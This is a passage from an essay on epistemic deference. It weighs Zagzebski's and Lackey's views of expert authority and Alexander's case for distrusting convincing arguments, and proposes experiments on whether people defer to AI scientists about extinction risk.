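Philosophers disagree about whether a person who accepts an expert's authority should still weigh her own reasons. Linda Zagzebski argues that she shouldn't. According to Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Zagzebski thinks an authority's belief gives other people a reason that replaces the ones they already had. Similarly, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it sets aside her other reasons, such as being in a hurry, even though they still exist. On Zagzebski's view, authority screens off argument, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky recommends.

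The main argument for this view comes from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. Suppose an expert is right more often than you are. If you form your own opinion first and then give hers extra weight, you will still sometimes overrule her, and in those cases you will make as many mistakes as before. You can match her record only by always following her. Zagzebski adds the example of a light that flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green only 75% of the time and are right about 62% of the time.

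Lackey answers that a person could get the rats' score without setting aside her own evidence, by treating the expert's view as evidence so strong that it always outweighs hers. She could do even better by following the expert except when she knows the expert is wrong, which requires her own evidence.

Lackey has other objections to replacing one's reasons:

- A member of a cult could rationally believe whatever the cult teaches, if her upbringing makes its leaders seem like the best guides to the truth.
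- If a trusted pastor says that women are morally inferior to men, his listener has good evidence that he is wrong, but she has set it aside.
- When two authorities disagree, she has nothing left with which to choose between them.
- If she later loses faith in an authority, she may find that she never gathered any evidence of her own.

Zagzebski replies to the pastor example that an outrageous claim can be a reason to stop treating someone as an authority. If your doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you would trust your own judgement about the pills more than your judgement that she is a good doctor. Lackey thinks this reply concedes the point, because noticing that a claim is outrageous means weighing it against what you already know. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), Zagzebski replies to other critics that the final test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious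 reflection on everything in one's mind, now and in the future. That test would eventually expose many false authorities, but it might take a lifetime for someone in a closed community.

*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) raises a problem that applies well to AI. Suppose a student accepts the four steps and then learns that Bengio accepts them for the same reasons. On Zagzebski's view, the student should then believe in the danger because Bengio does, and set aside the reasons that convinced them both. She would understand her own belief less well because an expert agreed with her.

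Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose opinions people weigh with their other evidence, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses for both sides. An adviser must also be able to explain her opinion. Lackey imagines an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on a competent colleague's word and without having seen the test results. The diagnosis is correct, but she can't answer any of his questions. The 2023 statement leaves readers in much the same position as this patient, although many of the signatories could answer questions if asked.

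Lackey has the better case about how people should reason, particularly where experts disagree. But in practice her view and Zagzebski's can lead to the same answer. A reader who knows almost nothing about AI has hardly any reasons of her own, so she will end up near the scientists' estimate on either view. To find out whether the scientists' view had replaced her reasons or only outweighed them, an experiment would have to give her good evidence against it.

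### The case for distrusting a convincing argument

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that a convincing argument is always at least some evidence, as this report has assumed so far. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in ways that historians reject. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to him, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive and contradicted each other. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

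His reasoning follows from Bayes' rule. If false arguments in a field are as likely to sound convincing as true ones, the ratio for a convincing argument is 1, and the reader's estimate should stay at 5%. If 90% of true arguments and 80% of false ones sound convincing, the estimate should rise only to 5.6%. On this view, people who hear the four steps, can't find a flaw and still refuse to worry may be reasoning well. Alexander thinks most people need this defence, because a clever politician or swindler could otherwise talk them into anything.

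He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and ignores arguments mainly in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive ones. He is also glad that some people keep taking strange arguments seriously, because only they can discover that a basic belief is wrong.

One difficulty with applying his advice to AI is that he could defer to historians, who overwhelmingly reject Velikovsky, while AI researchers disagree about extinction. Someone who gives up on the arguments about AI still has to choose between experts. The rule also applies to reassuring arguments, so someone who ignores the four steps because he could be fooled should be equally suspicious of a clever essay arguing that AI systems will be harmless.

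Respected people can also be wrong together. A law student who commented on the essay had been studying compulsory sterilisation in the United States. Nearly everyone involved, up to the Supreme Court, had convincing legal and scientific arguments for it, and only one justice dissented when the court upheld it. This history gives as much reason to doubt what prestigious people believe as it does to distrust arguments.

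The advice is most useful for a reader who has heard only one side. Like Alexander, she can test herself by reading the best case against the four steps and asking whether she finds it just as convincing. If she does, her first reaction was poor evidence that the four steps are right, but if she can explain where the opposing case goes wrong, she has some reason to trust her judgement.

### A large effect of names doesn't show blind trust

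People can respond strongly to the names on the 2023 statement without following them blindly. The reader in the opening example applied Bayes' rule and gave more weight to the endorsement than to the argument.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that laypeople's trust in experts is necessarily blind, because laypeople don't have the experts' reasons. Goldman replies that they can still have reasons to think the experts' reasons are good. The Czech adults who got vaccinated after learning what doctors thought may have known no immunology, but they knew that doctors are trained in medicine and were taking the vaccine themselves.

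A large effect may not even come from trust, since names can also draw attention to the arguments.

### A small effect of names doesn't show independent thought

Suppose a woman read about the 2023 statement on the day of its release and raised her P(doom) from 5% to 14% only because she trusted Hinton and Bengio, who had signed it. If she is reminded in a 2026 survey that they signed it, she learns nothing new and should stay at 14%. The experiment would show no effect, even though her extra concern came from deference. Earlier exposure to the warnings can therefore make the people who defer most appear to defer least.

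Trust can also hide behind the number in a message, as the experts' 5% may have done in Grace and Young's polls.

Others may ignore AI scientists because they defer to somebody else, such as a president, a pastor or a brother who works in software. Some people hardly read the text. To show independent thought, researchers would need evidence that people had considered the question, not just that one list of names didn't change their minds.

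### A large effect of an argument doesn't show good reasoning

Velikovsky's argument had an enormous effect on Alexander when he read it, but he now thinks he was simply gullible. A participant who reads the four steps and becomes much more worried could be making the same mistake. She may also have trusted the anonymous writer, or interpreted an ambiguous step based on what she already believed. In Grace and Young's polls, people found a text about AI and music roughly as compelling as most of the real arguments.

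A small effect doesn't show bad reasoning either. The self-described experts at Harvard hardly changed their estimates, but they had probably taken most of Soares's arguments into account years earlier. Someone who finds an argument clever but knows she can't evaluate it may also be right not to change her estimate.

### Results that would show deference

Researchers could get better evidence by varying the features that should matter to someone who defers for good reasons and checking whether her response changes with them. The table shows what to expect from three kinds of reader, though most people are a mixture.

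| Change to the experiment | Trusts experts for good reasons | Trusts any impressive name | Judges the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace AI scientists with equally famous people from other fields | Responds less | Responds as before | Little difference |
| Reveal that all the experts took their view from one colleague | Responds less | Responds as before | Little difference |
| Replace a strong argument with a weak one | Little difference | Little difference | Responds less |
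| Report that the experts have changed their minds | Becomes less worried | Becomes less worried | Changes less, and wants to know why |

To test whether people respond to expertise, a researcher could compare Hinton and Bengio with two Nobel laureates in literature. The two pairs should be equally well known, or the test will partly measure fame. If the scientists raised concern by 4 points and the writers by 2, detecting the difference would take about 2,450 people in each group, under the assumptions used for the four-arm experiment.

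The test of independence could describe 20 scientists who all fear extinction. One group of participants would read that the scientists had studied the question separately, and another that the same lecture had persuaded them all. People who defer sensibly should be less impressed by the second description. There is some reason to expect this, because the students in Darke and colleagues' experiment noticed the size of a poll when the issue affected them.

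Researchers could test whether people respond to argument quality by giving them strong and weak versions of the four steps, each with and without a named source. If the strong and weak versions raised concern equally, even a large effect would not be evidence of good reasoning.

The most direct test of deference is whether people change their minds when experts recant. According to a review of Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority*, following an authority means that you would have believed the opposite if the authority had. So people who defer to AI scientists should be as ready to be reassured by them as to be alarmed. Those who accept the warning but dismiss the reassurance are choosing the experts who suit them.

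A researcher could give one group the endorsement and another the argument, then tell both that several leading AI scientists no longer consider extinction a serious risk. If concern fell much further in the group that had read the endorsement, that would be good evidence that its members had been relying on the scientists. It would be dishonest to claim that Hinton had changed his mind when he hadn't, so the experiment should use a real change of opinion or ask people to imagine one.

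The group that read the argument should become somewhat less worried too. When people who understand a subject abandon a conclusion, they have probably found a problem with it. Suppose the woman who reached 24% learns that the scientists have changed their minds, and thinks this reversal is a third as likely if the danger is real as it is if the danger isn't. If she replaces the original factor of three with one third and keeps her factor of two for the argument, she should drop to about 3%, which is lower than where she started. A big drop therefore wouldn't prove that she had never thought about the argument.

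The researcher should then tell some people that the scientists changed their minds for a good reason, and tell others that they did so for a poor one. If a sound technical solution to the problem of AI systems' goals reassured people no more than a vague remark about progress, people would be following the scientists' conclusions without judging their reasons.
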